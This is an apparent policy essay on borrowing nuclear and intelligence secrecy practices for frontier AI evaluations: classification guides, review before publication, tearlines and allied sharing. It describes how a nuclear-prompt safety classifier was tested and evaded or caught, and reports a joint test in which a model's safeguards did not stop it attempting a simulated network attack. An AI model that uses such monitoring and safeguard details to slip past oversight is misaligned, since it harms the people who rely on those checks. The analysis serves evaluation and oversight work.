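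Woodruff resigned his post in October 1985. In a grievance, he accused Batzel of downgrading him to an entry-level analyst and keeping him out of sight (Los Angeles Times, *Teller Gave Flawed Data on X-Ray Laser, Scientist Says*, 1987). The University of California, which ran the laboratory, called the technical dispute a valid difference of opinion. Energy Secretary John Herrington wanted such disputes "fought out inside the lab" (Los Angeles Times, *Energy Secretary Warns Weapons Scientists Not to Disagree in Public*).

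The evidence is more mixed than Woodruff's complaint suggests. GAO found that he had given his views to the science adviser and the arms negotiator in person, and that Livermore's official statements, including some of his own, resembled most of the claims he objected to. The scientists GAO interviewed disagreed about who was right, and GAO did not try to decide. Even so, people at both laboratories had noticed the measurement problem well before the CIA briefing. The second team worked as intended, but nothing guaranteed that its findings would reach the officials who needed them. The "without change" rule now provides that guarantee for the annual assessments, but not for claims about a promising new weapon.

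### One agency sets the test and marks it

The government's arrangement for AI has no second team to review the first team's work. Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the classified threshold for a model's hacking abilities and decides which models meet it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that nobody outside this process has the expertise and standing to catch an error.

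Using one agency has some advantages. The NSA knows a great deal about hacking, each additional reviewer adds a risk of leaks, and developers take part voluntarily, so a mistaken designation harms them less than a ban would. But if the threshold is too high, a dangerous model could get through without anyone outside noticing.

Liu wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research and development centers as independent assessors. These centers are nonprofits that work mainly for the government under long-term agreements. Liu suggests those run by MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT and Carnegie Mellon University. They don't depend on AI developers for money, and the government would keep the final decision, as it does when outside assessors check the security of cloud services for federal agencies. Liu concedes that another step would take time and resources, but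 considers this manageable because the centers already have Defense Department contracts, secure facilities and technical staff.

The proposal would make the assessors independent of developers but not of the government. The NSA sponsors the Institute for Defense Analyses center on Liu's list, so that center would check the work of its main customer. An assessor that depends on the government can still criticize it. MITRE administers JASON, which has given the NNSA unwelcome advice about plutonium. But the NNSA can't easily suppress a study that Congress has ordered, and an assessor hired by the Defense Department would need similar protection, such as a right to send its findings to Congress unaltered.

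An assessor who only reads the NSA's standard would also do less than Livermore does for Los Alamos. To follow the laboratories more closely, two centers would build separate tests, run them on the same model and explain any difference in the results. That would cost much more than Liu's plan, and the centers would need to finish in weeks. Two teams that independently reassessed the W76 warhead in the 1990s took more than a year, and the laboratories later switched to smaller reviews that they found less cumbersome.

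### Which conditions AI evaluation meets

Several companies, government institutes and independent groups can already test a frontier model. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's released models and published the results. But the weapons laboratories' assessments work partly because neither side gains from the other's failure. AI companies are commercial rivals, so one that reviewed another's unreleased model would be more like the competing Reliable Replacement Warhead teams. A government institute or nonprofit would be a better second team.

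AI evaluation mostly lacks shared data. A developer can choose what an outside tester sees, and no law entitles the tester to the transcripts, the elicitation notes or the version of the model without safeguards. Export rules can block sharing even when the developer is willing. The Frontier Model Forum's tiers allow member companies to exchange detailed findings but do not require them to.

Career incentives are harder to judge. Academics can build a reputation by exposing flaws in a public benchmark, but not in a secret one they have never seen. Outside testers often need the developer's permission for their next test, which gives them a reason to be tactful. The weapons laboratories have less of this problem because the government pays both of them regardless of what they find, but Woodruff's case suggests that this protects people who criticize the other laboratory more than people who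 criticize their own.

AI evaluators have one large advantage in being able to run the same model thousands of times. But they can't let a real attacker try to use it, so for the question that matters most they have to compare imperfect substitutes, as weapons designers have since 1992.

In the sample evaluation, a second team could write 300 new biology questions without seeing the first team's answer key. Suppose the model scores 50% on the new test instead of 62%. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about eight points, so the teams would need to explain the 12-point drop. If human experts also did worse on the new questions, scoring 43% instead of 55%, the second test was probably just harder, and the model would still lead by seven points. If the experts still scored 55%, the model would beat them on the first test but not on the second, and the teams would have to compare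 their questions and elicitation methods. The drawback of this approach is that somebody has to keep a second answer key secret.

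## Classification guides and review before publication

Somebody also has to sort a second answer key into public and secret parts. Federal agencies do this with millions of documents a year. They separate the decision that a kind of information is secret from the routine work of marking each document that contains it.

An official with original classification authority decides whether to classify information and records the decision in a classification guide, which lists topics and explains how to treat each one. The National Archives counted only 2,326 of these officials in fiscal year 2012, down from 7,149 in 1980. Everyone else who writes about the subject does "derivative" classification, which means finding the topic in the guide or an earlier document and copying its level and end date. In fiscal year 2016, agencies reported 39,240 original decisions and 55,206,368 derivative ones,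 according to infoDOCKET's *National Archives Information Security Oversight Office Releases Annual Report to the President* (2017). That is about 1,400 derivative decisions for each original one, so a badly written entry can cause many mistakes.

Copying from classified sources also tends to prolong secrecy. Under the Obama administration's order, someone who draws on several sources must use the longest duration among them. A report that takes one fact from a 25-year source and everything else from 10-year sources is therefore classified for 25 years.

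### What an entry contains

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) released its 2014 guide, with some redactions, after a freedom-of-information request. The Federation of American Scientists quotes several entries. The office's existence is unclassified, and so is the location of its headquarters, but a list of its other sites is not. An entry has four main parts:

- **Topic:** "the names and abbreviations of ODNI locations in the Washington Metropolitan Area".
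- **Level:** Secret.
- **Reason:** a citation to one of the subjects listed in the classification order, in this case presumably intelligence activities.
- **Duration:** a date or event that ends the classification. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Classified National Security Information* (2010), the official must first look for one less than 10 years away before falling back on the 10-year default or the 25-year maximum.

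The Department of Defense manual *Original Classification Authority and Writing a Security Classification Guide* (2025) calls for three short statements with each classified entry in a guide: why the information is valuable, what damage its release would do, and how people can discuss the subject without revealing it. The manual forbids ranges such as "Unclassified to Secret" because they leave the user to guess which level applies. If a topic can fall at two levels, the writer has to split it into two entries.

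A guide for hazardous science can be public. FEMA's *Security Classification Levels for Non-Traditional Agents* sorts unclassified information about certain chemical agents into what agencies may publish and what they should restrict. Agencies can publish names, symptoms and treatments, while the government's own toxicity reports stay restricted. They can describe in words how long an agent persists, but can't give measured figures.

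### One report on its way to publication

If a physicist at a weapons laboratory wanted to publish a history of an old nuclear test, her draft would go through six stages under the Energy Department's rules in the Code of Federal Regulations.

1. **Author.** She marks the draft as a working paper at the highest level it might contain. She can keep it in that form for up to 180 days, as long as it stays within her group.
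2. **Derivative classifier.** A colleague trained in the subject checks the draft against the guide. If no entry fits, he can't improvise one. The question goes up to the department's director of classification, who has 30 days to say whether existing guidance covers it.
3. **Second reviewer.** Because the paper is for the public, the director's office or another authorized department official must review it too. The colleague may not cut the secret passages from a public version himself.
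4. **Redaction or rewriting.** Exact weapon yields are presumptively secret, but a test's date, location and yield range are presumptively not. The reviewer can black out the yield, or the author can write "less than 20 kilotons" instead. She can also move secret material into a classified addendum.
5. **Release.** The department clears the edited version. This is a separate step because "unclassified" does not mean "approved for the public," as ODNI's guide also warns its users.
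6. **Appeal.** If she thinks the yield should not be secret, she can challenge the decision without retribution. The agency owes her an initial response within 60 days. If the response doesn't satisfy her, or 180 days pass without one, she can appeal to the director of classification and then to the head of the department's safety and security office.

The last appeal for ordinary classified information is to a panel of officials from several agencies. Someone challenging a classification can appeal to the panel after 120 days without an answer. An AI company could release a new model before either process finished.

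### Why cleared scientists don't comment on leaks

Review covers what insiders write, but insiders can also reveal secrets by reacting to what outsiders write. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Management of Restricted Data (RD), Formerly Restricted Data (FRD)* therefore forbids anyone with access to nuclear secrets from confirming or expanding on suspected secrets in open publications. They may not say whether a passage is classified or accurate. In the Progressive case, however, the government attested to the accuracy of Howard Morland's design in its own sworn statements.

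AI evaluators need a similar rule against commenting on apparent leaks. If someone posts what looks like the answer key from the sample evaluation and an evaluator points out three wrong answers, readers can infer that the other 297 are right. The rule works only if evaluators also stay silent about obvious fakes, because if they denied those, their silence about a real leak would confirm it. This means the people best able to correct a false rumor about a dangerous model can't do so.

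### Former officials and *Edgar v. Haines*

Many people who have had access to secrets must submit their writing for review after they leave the government, in some cases for life. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's profits from a book he had not submitted, though the government did not claim the book contained classified information.

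Five former officials challenged the system in 2019, in a case that became *Edgar v. Haines*. They argued that the rules of the CIA, the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and ODNI were too vague, set no firm deadlines and let reviewers cut material that was not secret. One of them, the former Navy investigator Mark Fallon, had waited months for the Pentagon to review his book on interrogation, which came back with 113 redactions. A federal appeals court ruled against them in 2021. It applied *Snepp*, found the rules a reasonable way to protect secrets, and noted that authors could still sue over particular cuts. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2022.

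Suing over each cut is slow and expensive, and former officials have few alternatives. The classification order's challenge procedure excludes documents that authors submit under a nondisclosure agreement.

An AI company can impose similar review on outside testers by contract, and the contract need not require the company to show that a passage is dangerous before cutting it. A fairer contract would let the company cut only what a guide already lists, and would treat 30 days without a reply as approval.

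### Black boxes that hid nothing

In 2005 the US military posted a report on the shooting of an Italian intelligence officer at a checkpoint in Iraq. Someone had drawn black boxes over the classified passages but left the text in the file, so readers could see it by copying and pasting it elsewhere. Britain's Ministry of Defence made the same mistake in 2011 with a report on nuclear submarines.

Deleting the text properly solves that problem but doesn't prevent inconsistent redactions. In 2010, Thomas Blanton of the National Security Archive, a private research group, told Congress about a White House document that the same reviewer had handled twice. The redactions in the two released versions covered nearly opposite parts, so a reader with both could see almost the whole document.

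Rewriting a sensitive passage is often safer than blacking it out, because a black box shows where the secret is and roughly how long it is. A language model might also guess the missing words from the surrounding text, so a company should test whether its own models can do this before it publishes a redacted transcript.

### How good the guides are

The order requires agencies to review their guides periodically. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Fundamental Classification Guidance Review (FCGR)* lists rounds in 2012, 2017 and 2022. In the 2012 round, agencies examined 3,103 guides and canceled or consolidated 869 (28%), according to the National Archives' *Information Security Oversight Office Releases Report on Classification Guidance Reviews* (2012). The Department of Homeland Security (2012) cut its 74 guides by 39%.

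These cuts are a poor measure of how much information became public. The Federation of American Scientists' *Fundamental Classification Review Yields Uncertain Results* points out that canceling the guide for a program that has ended, or merging two guides that agree, changes nothing. Three Pentagon bodies reported that the review had declassified none of their information. The National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, canceled or consolidated 37 of its 67 guides but lowered the classification level of only five items, according to its *Final Report on Fundamental Classification Guidance Review* (2012). Ten years later, the Department of Defense's *Fiscal Year 2022 Fundamental Classification Guidance Review* (2022) reported a fall from 2,139 guides to 1,810. That review shortened the duration of secrecy in one case and lengthened it in three.

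Guides seem to reduce improvisation. Original classification decisions fell by 43% between 2010 and 2011, and the oversight office attributed the drop mainly to greater use of guides. But most secrecy comes from derivative decisions, so this doesn't show that agencies kept fewer secrets.

There is less evidence on how often classifiers disagree. In 2006 the oversight office checked 1,353 records that agencies had pulled from open shelves at the National Archives. It found that 64% met the standard for classification, 24% clearly did not, and 12% were questionable. The same year, congressional auditors questioned the classification of 29 of the 111 Pentagon documents in a nonrandom sample. Both exercises compared a classifier's decision with a later reviewer's. A better test would have several classifiers mark the same document independently, but no large public study of that kind appears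 to exist.

A company could test its classification guide in a day by having two reviewers read the same 100 transcript passages. Suppose each reviewer marks 20 as dangerous and they agree on 88 of the 100. They have only 14 dangerous passages in common, and each has marked six that the other would have released, so the high overall agreement is misleading. The company should rewrite the guide before relying on either reviewer.

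### A ten-row guide for the sample evaluation

As of early December 2026, no AI company or government institute appears to have published an item-by-item guide for its dangerous-capability evaluations. The Frontier Model Forum's reporting tiers come closest, but they cover broad groups of information, and each company decides where a particular item belongs.

The Pentagon's AI office wrote a classification guide for its own projects. In the 2022 review, it recommended general principles rather than a guide for all of the Pentagon's AI work, which it concluded was not feasible because AI changes too quickly and the projects vary too much. Both objections are weaker for a single test, which has a known list of contents. Guides can also change faster than the five-year cycle suggests. The agency that analyzes satellite imagery told the same review that it updates its guide in weeks or months.

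The guide below has three release levels. "Public" means anyone, "reviewers" means trusted outside experts who have signed an agreement, and "core team" means named employees and contractors. Export rules still apply, so the third foreign evaluator may need a license to see some material that the guide would allow.

| Row | Item | Release level | Reason | End of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Existence, dates and domain of the test | Public | Readers should know about every test, including the ones that go badly | No control |
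| 2 | Number of questions and long tasks | Public | Readers need it to calculate the margin of error | No control |
| 3 | Overall scores of the model and the experts | Public | They indicate the risk without teaching a method | No control |
| 4 | Scores by topic, with letters for names | Public | They show uneven ability without naming a subject | No control |
| 5 | Topic names | Reviewers | Combined with row 4, they show what worries the testers | When the company retires the test |
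| 6 | Elicitation hours and general approach | Public | Readers need to judge how hard the testers tried | No control |
| 7 | Exact prompts and tool settings | Reviewers | An attacker could reuse them | When the company withdraws the model |
| 8 | One sample question, without its answer | Public | Outsiders can judge its quality | No control |
| 9 | Transcripts | Core team | They may contain correct, dangerous answers | After two years, when a reviewer sorts them under rows 7 and 10 |
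| 10 | Reference answers | Core team | An expert has confirmed that they are right | After ten years, unless a review renews the control |

Elicitation has two rows because the Pentagon forbids ranges in its guides. If a single row were marked with the range "public to reviewers," each author would have to decide how much detail to make public.

Suppose a paragraph of the company's internal report reads as follows, with square brackets standing for details that the guide protects:

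> The model answered 186 of 300 questions correctly (62%), compared with 55% for our experts. On [name of topic C] it got 24 of 40. It finished 9 of the 40 long tasks at first, and 22 after one evaluator tried [exact prompt and tool settings]. Transcript 118 contains [a complete answer to question 212].

After review, the public version might read:

> The model answered 186 of 300 questions correctly (62%), compared with 55% for our experts. On topic C, one of ten topics, it answered 24 of 40 correctly. We spent 120 hours on elicitation, mainly changing the model's prompts and software tools. This raised the number of long tasks it finished from 9 to 22 out of 40. We have withheld the topic names (row 5), the prompts and settings (row 7), and the transcripts (row 9).

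The public version has no blacked-out text, and readers can see which kinds of detail were left out and why. It also keeps the most awkward fact in the paragraph, that the company's first attempt found less than half of what the model could do. Readers still can't tell how dangerous the 22 tasks are, so the reviewers have to judge that.

### Writing the guide before the test

The classification order bans using secrecy to prevent embarrassment, but the ban is hard to enforce because it depends on motive, and an official can nearly always give another reason for secrecy. Even an honest company has this problem if it decides what to withhold after seeing its results. Outsiders can't tell whether it withheld the topic-by-topic scores because publishing them would be dangerous or because the test was poor.

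A guide written before the first prompt largely removes that doubt. The company has promised to publish the overall score whether it is 20% or 90%, so if the score is missing, readers know the company broke its own rule. The Pentagon similarly tells its officials to issue guides as early as practical in a program, though mainly so that people protect the right things from the start.

Readers need proof of when the guide was written. The Pentagon doesn't release even its unclassified guides, because a list of sensitive topics can be revealing. The ten rows name no hazard, so the company could publish them and announce that a test is about to begin. Without that announcement, it could drop a test that went badly and never mention it. The company could send a more detailed guide to an outside body that confirms when the guide arrived.

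A company could still cheat by writing the rows so broadly that they cover anything unwelcome, and readers should be suspicious of a guide that marks most results "core team." An honest company may also get a result that no row covers, such as a model proposing a dangerous method nobody had thought to ask about. As under the nuclear rules, the company could protect the new material until someone decides how to classify it, with a limit of, say, 30 days. But an outside reviewer should make that decision, and the company should publish the date and general reason for any row it adds.

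## Unclassified summaries of secret assessments

A classification guide specifies which details an author may publish, but a company could follow its guide and still mislead readers about what it found. American intelligence agencies face the same problem when they write a less secret version of a secret report. They usually use a tearline, a passage that gives the substance of the report at a lower classification. It traditionally sat below a line on the page, so the recipient could tear it off and pass it on.

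### What a tearline has to keep

The agency that produced the report also writes the tearline. Under ODNI's 2012 directive *Tearline Production and Dissemination*, another agency can request a tearline and suggest wording, which the originator must approve. Routine requests should get an answer within seven days and urgent ones within 24 hours. An originator that refuses must give a reason, and the requester can appeal.

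The authors may leave out eight categories of information:

- details that identify a source, and related operational information
- counterintelligence
- covert action
- information that a foreign government has restricted
- information from sensitive foreign partners
- sensitive compartmented information
- anything a court has ordered them not to share
- anything else the agency's head exempts with the agreement of the Director of National Intelligence

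The last category is open-ended, but none of the eight is meant to cover analysts' doubts. The facts and judgments that remain must be consistent with the full report. A later directive, ODNI's *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products* (2017), extends this requirement to confidence levels and the wording used to express probability.

ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) distinguishes likelihood from confidence. Likelihood is the chance that something will happen, and the directive assigns numbers to the usual words, so "likely" means 55% to 80% and "very likely" means 80% to 95%. Confidence describes how good the evidence and reasoning are. An analyst can think an event very likely but have little confidence in that judgment because it rests on one doubtful source. The directive forbids giving a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence because readers tend to confuse them.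 Analysts must also describe the quality of their sources and tell readers about significant disagreements between agencies.

The tearline directive, however, doesn't require authors to tell readers what kinds of information they left out, so a tearline can agree with the full report on every point it mentions and still mislead by omission.

### The Iraq white paper

In October 2002, while Congress was debating whether to authorize war against Iraq, the intelligence agencies finished a classified National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons. A few days later the government published an unclassified white paper on the same subject. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence compared the two in its 2004 *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq*.

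| Subject | Classified estimate | Public white paper |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons programs in general | "We judge that" Iraq has continued them | Iraq has continued them |
| Chemical weapons | Probably at least 100 metric tons and possibly 500, though "we have little specific information" | Probably "a few hundred metric tons" |
| Delivery of biological weapons | By bombs, missiles, aerial sprayers and covert operatives | The same list, "including potentially against the US Homeland" |
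| Aluminum tubes | The Energy Department and the State Department's intelligence bureau doubt that Iraq wants them for enriching uranium | "Some" specialists think they are probably for conventional weapons |
| Drones | Air Force intelligence doubts that their main purpose is to deliver chemical or biological weapons | No dissent |

The committee concluded that removing the caveats had misrepresented the agencies' judgments to the public. It also pointed out that the dissenting agencies were widely regarded as the main experts on the disputed subjects. The Energy Department, for example, knew more than anyone else in the government about uranium enrichment centrifuges. A reader told only that "some" specialists disagreed would naturally have sided with the majority.

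Few of these omissions protected a source. Publishing the words "we judge" would have revealed nothing about spies or satellites, and the government released the estimate's main judgments, including the dissents, in July 2003, after the invasion of Iraq.

Part of the explanation may be innocent, since officials had started drafting the white paper months before the estimate and then combined the two in a hurry. But Paul Pillar, an intelligence officer who helped write the white paper, told PBS in 2006 that its purpose was to strengthen the public case for war, and that he regretted his role.

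An accurate summary would still have contained the biggest mistake, because the classified estimate itself expressed high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Inspectors found no stockpiles after the invasion. They also concluded that the tubes were for rockets, as the Energy Department had suspected. The white paper repeated the mistake about chemical and biological weapons and removed or weakened the passages that might have made a reader doubt it.

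### A list of warning signs for nuclear conversations

The list of warning signs that the NNSA gave Anthropic was, in effect, a tearline for engineers. It identified which conversations to look for without revealing the secrets that made them dangerous.

Anthropic built a classifier from the list, and the two sides then had to test it without sharing their confidential material. Anthropic took example prompts from the NNSA, generated hundreds of artificial ones and ran them through the classifier. The NNSA checked whether the results matched the expected labels, and Anthropic made corrections and repeated the process. In preliminary testing, the classifier caught 94.8% of the nuclear weapons prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Its overall accuracy was 96.2%.

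If the classifier made no mistakes on harmless prompts, all its errors were among the 5.2% of harmful prompts it missed. An overall error rate of 3.8% would then mean that about 73% of the test prompts were harmful (3.8 divided by 5.2). In real traffic, conversations about building nuclear weapons are very rare. Suppose there are 100 in a million, and the classifier wrongly flags one in every 1,000 harmless conversations. It would catch about 95 harmful conversations and flag about 1,000 harmless ones. The test included at most a few hundred harmless prompts, which is too few to rule out a false alarm rate of one in 1,000.

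Once Anthropic began using the classifier on a share of Claude's traffic, it raised false alarms on some conversations that were only about nuclear news from the Middle East. A second system, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic's own red team, whose members didn't know it was running. This is better evidence that the classifier works than its results on the artificial prompts, although people paid to write alarming questions may be easier to catch than someone trying to avoid attention.

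Anthropic also published a shorter announcement that gives the 96% figure and calls the testing preliminary, but does not mention the artificial prompts or the false alarms. It points readers to the full account, where they can quickly find these caveats, whereas readers of the Iraq white paper could not read the full assessment.

This exchange worked because engineers could act on the list and the NNSA could check the result, while each side kept its own secrets. But if the list is missing a warning sign, nobody at Anthropic is well placed to notice.

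### The encryption warnings of December 2026

Officials faced a harder case when they had to warn everyone at once. On December 2, 2026, the NSA and two other US agencies announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use." The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat." The same day, the NSA separately told operators of classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which should resist future quantum computers. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* reports that eight technology companies backed the advice.

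On December 3, Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said the warning was separate from research Anthropic had published two days before the warning. Many people had assumed the warning was about that research, which described a theoretical quantum attack on the *new* kind of encryption. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) quotes Whitehouse as calling the discovery behind the warning new and valid. He said it affected other algorithms that were already in use, but would not name them or say whether an attack needed a quantum computer. He referred questions about who had made the discovery to the NSA. The agencies also withheld how much weaker the algorithms had become and what an attack would cost.

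Specialists tried to work out the rest. In its technical guidance, the NSA tells operators to look for several older methods, including the 256-bit elliptic curves that protect much of the web, but it doesn't flag RSA, the other main method. From this, Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred that those curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought." Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure, because the agency's earlier guidance had already favored larger curves and RSA, so the list might have looked the same without any discovery. A cryptographer quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to breaking news from tech companies* offered three explanations: a new attack on ordinary computers, a more efficient quantum attack, or better error correction for quantum computers. He thought no public information favored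 one over the others.

People with inside information didn't settle the matter. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing and advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. But Valsorda thought RSA might still work as a stopgap.

Valsorda and Hurst nevertheless agreed that the first step was to start using post-quantum encryption for any traffic that must stay secret for years. An attacker who records that traffic today can decrypt it later, whichever explanation is right. Governments had also been planning the change for years. People who couldn't check the warning could therefore still use it, since following it would make sense even if the discovery turned out to be minor.

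The advice was less helpful on how fast to move. Soghoian (2026) worries in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that a rushed upgrade will be expensive and could take important systems offline. An organization weighing that risk would want to know whether an ordinary computer is enough for an attack and roughly what one costs. Officials may have had good reason to withhold both details, since they would help an attacker decide where to look. But officials also gave no confidence level, and their main reassurance, that the threat was not "immediate and widespread", was ambiguous. As Valsorda points out, such a threat could still be immediate for a few targets if only a few attackers can afford it.

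Readers could learn more from what the agencies did. According to Valsorda, the NSA now allows a widely available method that combines old and new encryption, after years of advising against such combinations. An agency would be unlikely to reverse itself over a trivial finding. Britain kept its existing deadline of the end of 2030 for the most important systems, which suggests that its officials don't expect widespread attacks within months. The British statement is weaker confirmation that the discovery is real, because Whitehouse's agency, Martin reports, learned of it from the United States through classified channels.

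### A tearline for the sample evaluation

Suppose the company in the sample evaluation compared its model with 20 biologists who could use the internet but not AI. Its internal report expresses moderate confidence in the result because nobody outside the company has checked the answer key. Two of the 12 evaluators think the biologists had the wrong expertise. The company never tested whether the model helps novices in a laboratory. An 80-word tearline could read:

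> We judge that the model answers biology questions at least as well as experts. It scored 62% on 300 questions, against 55% for 20 biologists with internet access but no AI. It finished 22 of 40 long tasks. We have moderate confidence because no outsider has checked the answers. Two of our 12 evaluators think the biologists lacked the right expertise. We did not test whether the model helps novices in a laboratory. We withheld the questions, answers and transcripts.

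A company that wanted to release the model quickly might use its 80 words differently:

> Twelve evaluators from four countries tested our unreleased model on biology, using 300 questions and 40 long tasks. The model got more than a third of the questions wrong. On its first attempt, it failed to finish 31 of the 40 long tasks. Its overall score was broadly similar to human experts' scores. We found no evidence that it would help a novice do dangerous laboratory work. For security reasons, we cannot share further details.

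Every sentence in the second version is defensible, so checking the facts one by one would not reveal the problem. The two versions differ on six rules.

1. State the main judgment, how confident the authors are and why. The second version contains no judgment, so readers will probably supply a reassuring one.
2. Describe the comparison group and say who did better. "Broadly similar" hides the fact that the model beat the experts.
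3. Distinguish "we did not test" from "we found no evidence." The company found no evidence about novices because it never looked.
4. Report the result of the best attempt. The second version gives only the first attempt, before an evaluator improved the prompts and tools.
5. Include serious dissent and the reason for it. If the two evaluators are right, better-chosen experts might have beaten the model.
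6. Add nothing that the full report doesn't support, and tell readers what kinds of detail are missing. The Iraq white paper broke the first half of this rule when its authors added the American homeland to the list of possible targets.

An alarmist summary would break the same rules. A company that wanted attention could announce that its model "outperformed human experts in biology" without mentioning the dissent or the lack of a laboratory test.

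Readers can't tell from the summary alone whether it follows the rules. The intelligence directives mostly rely on the originating agency to make the summary match the full assessment, which is risky when the agency wants a particular reaction. When an AI company publishes a summary, someone outside the company who has read the full report should confirm that the two match. CAISI could do this in principle, though it has halted its own public reports.

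The outsider could ask ten people how the model compares with a typical specialist, five of whom have read only the summary and five the full report. If the two groups give very different answers, the company should rewrite the summary.

The company should also correct the summary when the facts change. ODNI requires agencies that change their view of a source's credibility to tell the tearline's recipients. If the company discovered that a length limit had lowered the model's score, it would need to tell everyone who had read the 62% figure.

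## Sharing classified tests between governments

An allied government that wanted to repeat the sample evaluation would need the questions, answers and methods, not just an 80-word summary. The United States has shared equally sensitive nuclear information with Britain since 1958, but its own law largely prevented this for the previous 12 years.

### The break of 1946 and the agreement of 1958

British scientists helped start the wartime bomb project, and some worked at Los Alamos. In the Quebec Agreement of 1943, Roosevelt and Churchill promised full collaboration and agreed that neither country would pass information to a third without the other's consent. A second agreement in 1944 extended the collaboration past the end of the war. But the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 treated Britain like any other foreign country. Congress had not seen the Quebec Agreement when it passed the Act, and American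 officials could not find their copy of the 1944 agreement, which was lost among Roosevelt's papers. Senator McMahon told Churchill in 1952 that Congress would not have passed the Act if senators had known about the Quebec Agreement.

The cutoff made Britain repeat work that its own scientists had helped to do. Talks on restoring the exchange collapsed in 1950 after the arrest of Klaus Fuchs, who had gone to Los Alamos with the British team. Britain tested an atomic bomb in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957.

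Congress amended the law in 1958, and the two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement that July. Under the amended Act, the United States can share weapon design information with another country only on these conditions:

- The President determines that sharing will promote American security without unreasonable risk.
- The other country is making "substantial and material contributions" to mutual defense.
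- It has already made substantial progress in developing nuclear weapons, and needs the information to improve them.
- Congress has 60 days to block the agreement.

The rule about progress means a country has to build a bomb before it can get help with one. Sharing gives away least under such a rule because the recipient already knows most of the answer. When British and American designers compared notes in 1958, Edward Teller reportedly remarked that the laws of physics seemed to work on both sides of the Atlantic. A similar rule for AI would limit the most dangerous reference answers to governments that could already write good tests themselves. Those governments would also be the best at finding mistakes.

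The agreement covers information on nuclear weapons, submarine reactors and nuclear threat reduction, as well as materials and technology, according to the Arms Control Association's *UK, U.S. Seek Indefinite Extension of Nuclear Cooperation Pact*. It does not allow either country to give the other a complete weapon. Much of the exchange happens in joint working groups, where scientists from both countries meet regularly to discuss one subject, such as explosives or warhead electronics. Neither government guarantees that what it shares is accurate, so the recipient has to check it.

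In July 2024 the United States and Britain removed a repeatedly extended end date from their Mutual Defense Agreement. The date had applied to transfers of nuclear material and equipment, according to *The United States and the United Kingdom amend the Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024) by IPFM, a group of independent nuclear experts. President Biden had to approve the change, and in the White House's *Presidential Determination* (2024) he found that Britain still met the test of "substantial and material contributions." The amendment also updated the classification levels of the information the two countries may exchange, according to a parliamentary briefing quoted in the UK Defence Journal's *Britain proposes removing expiry date from UK US nuke pact* (2024).

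### The general rules for allied secrets

Governments usually share other military secrets under a general security agreement. The United States has these agreements with dozens of countries, including one with Britain from 1961. They set the rules for whatever the governments choose to share, but don't oblige them to share anything.

The governments first match their classification levels, so that a Secret document gets equivalent protection in both countries. The levels can stop matching when one side changes its system. Britain abolished its Confidential level in 2014, so officials had to work out how Britain would protect American Confidential documents. Each government also accepts the other's clearances, so a British official with a British clearance doesn't need American vetting to read a Secret report that the United States has released to Britain.

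Under the principle of originator control, a government that receives classified information may not declassify it, use it for another purpose or pass it to a third country without the originating government's permission. In 2010 a British court ordered the publication of seven paragraphs summarizing American intelligence reports about the American treatment of Binyam Mohamed, a former Guantánamo detainee. The British government had warned that publishing them would damage cooperation. The judges accepted the principle but noted that an American court had already made similar findings public. Parliament later restricted the power of courts to order such disclosures.

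Originator control makes governments more willing to share, but it can stop the recipient from warning people who need to know. Originator control may be one reason British officials would not name the weakened encryption methods in December 2026, although they did not cite it.

### How far AUKUS loosened the licensing rules

Security agreements don't remove the need for export licenses. The United States relaxed its licensing requirement for Britain and Australia after the three countries formed AUKUS, a 2021 partnership to build nuclear-powered submarines and share other military technology, including AI. In December 2023 Congress told the State Department to exempt both allies from most ITAR licensing if their export controls were "comparable" to American ones. The exemption took effect in September 2024.

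Australia had to change its law to qualify. *A missed opportunity* (Walker-Munro, 2024) notes that a 2018 review concluded that comparing the Australian and American systems was neither possible nor useful. Australia nevertheless created its own version of the American deemed-export rule, with exceptions for citizens of about two dozen friendly states. An Australian university that employs foreign scientists may therefore need permits for work that previously required none.

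The exemption applies only to transfers among approved organizations in the three countries. It also excludes some missile and nuclear items, as well as chemical and biological agents, so the British AI Security Institute (AISI) still has to apply to the State Department to receive a test answer about a weaponized pathogen. Congress asked the department to decide applications from these allies faster, generally within 45 days. Biological weapons information stayed under case-by-case control even after years of negotiation between close allies, so AI companies can't expect a general exemption for it soon.

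### What the AI institutes exchange

In April 2024, AISI and its American counterpart, now called CAISI, signed a memorandum of understanding that provided for joint tests and shared research. Later that year the two institutes tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release and published reports on both. The developers had given each institute access voluntarily, and the memorandum gave neither a right to it.

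The most recent published joint test was of a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on July 23, a week after Moonshot released the model and before the planned release of its weights. In 41 tasks that involved turning flaws in Google Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks, Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, full control over what code the target runs. The best models reached it on an average of 20 tasks. The institutes also had Kimi K3 attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. It got to step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, but completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

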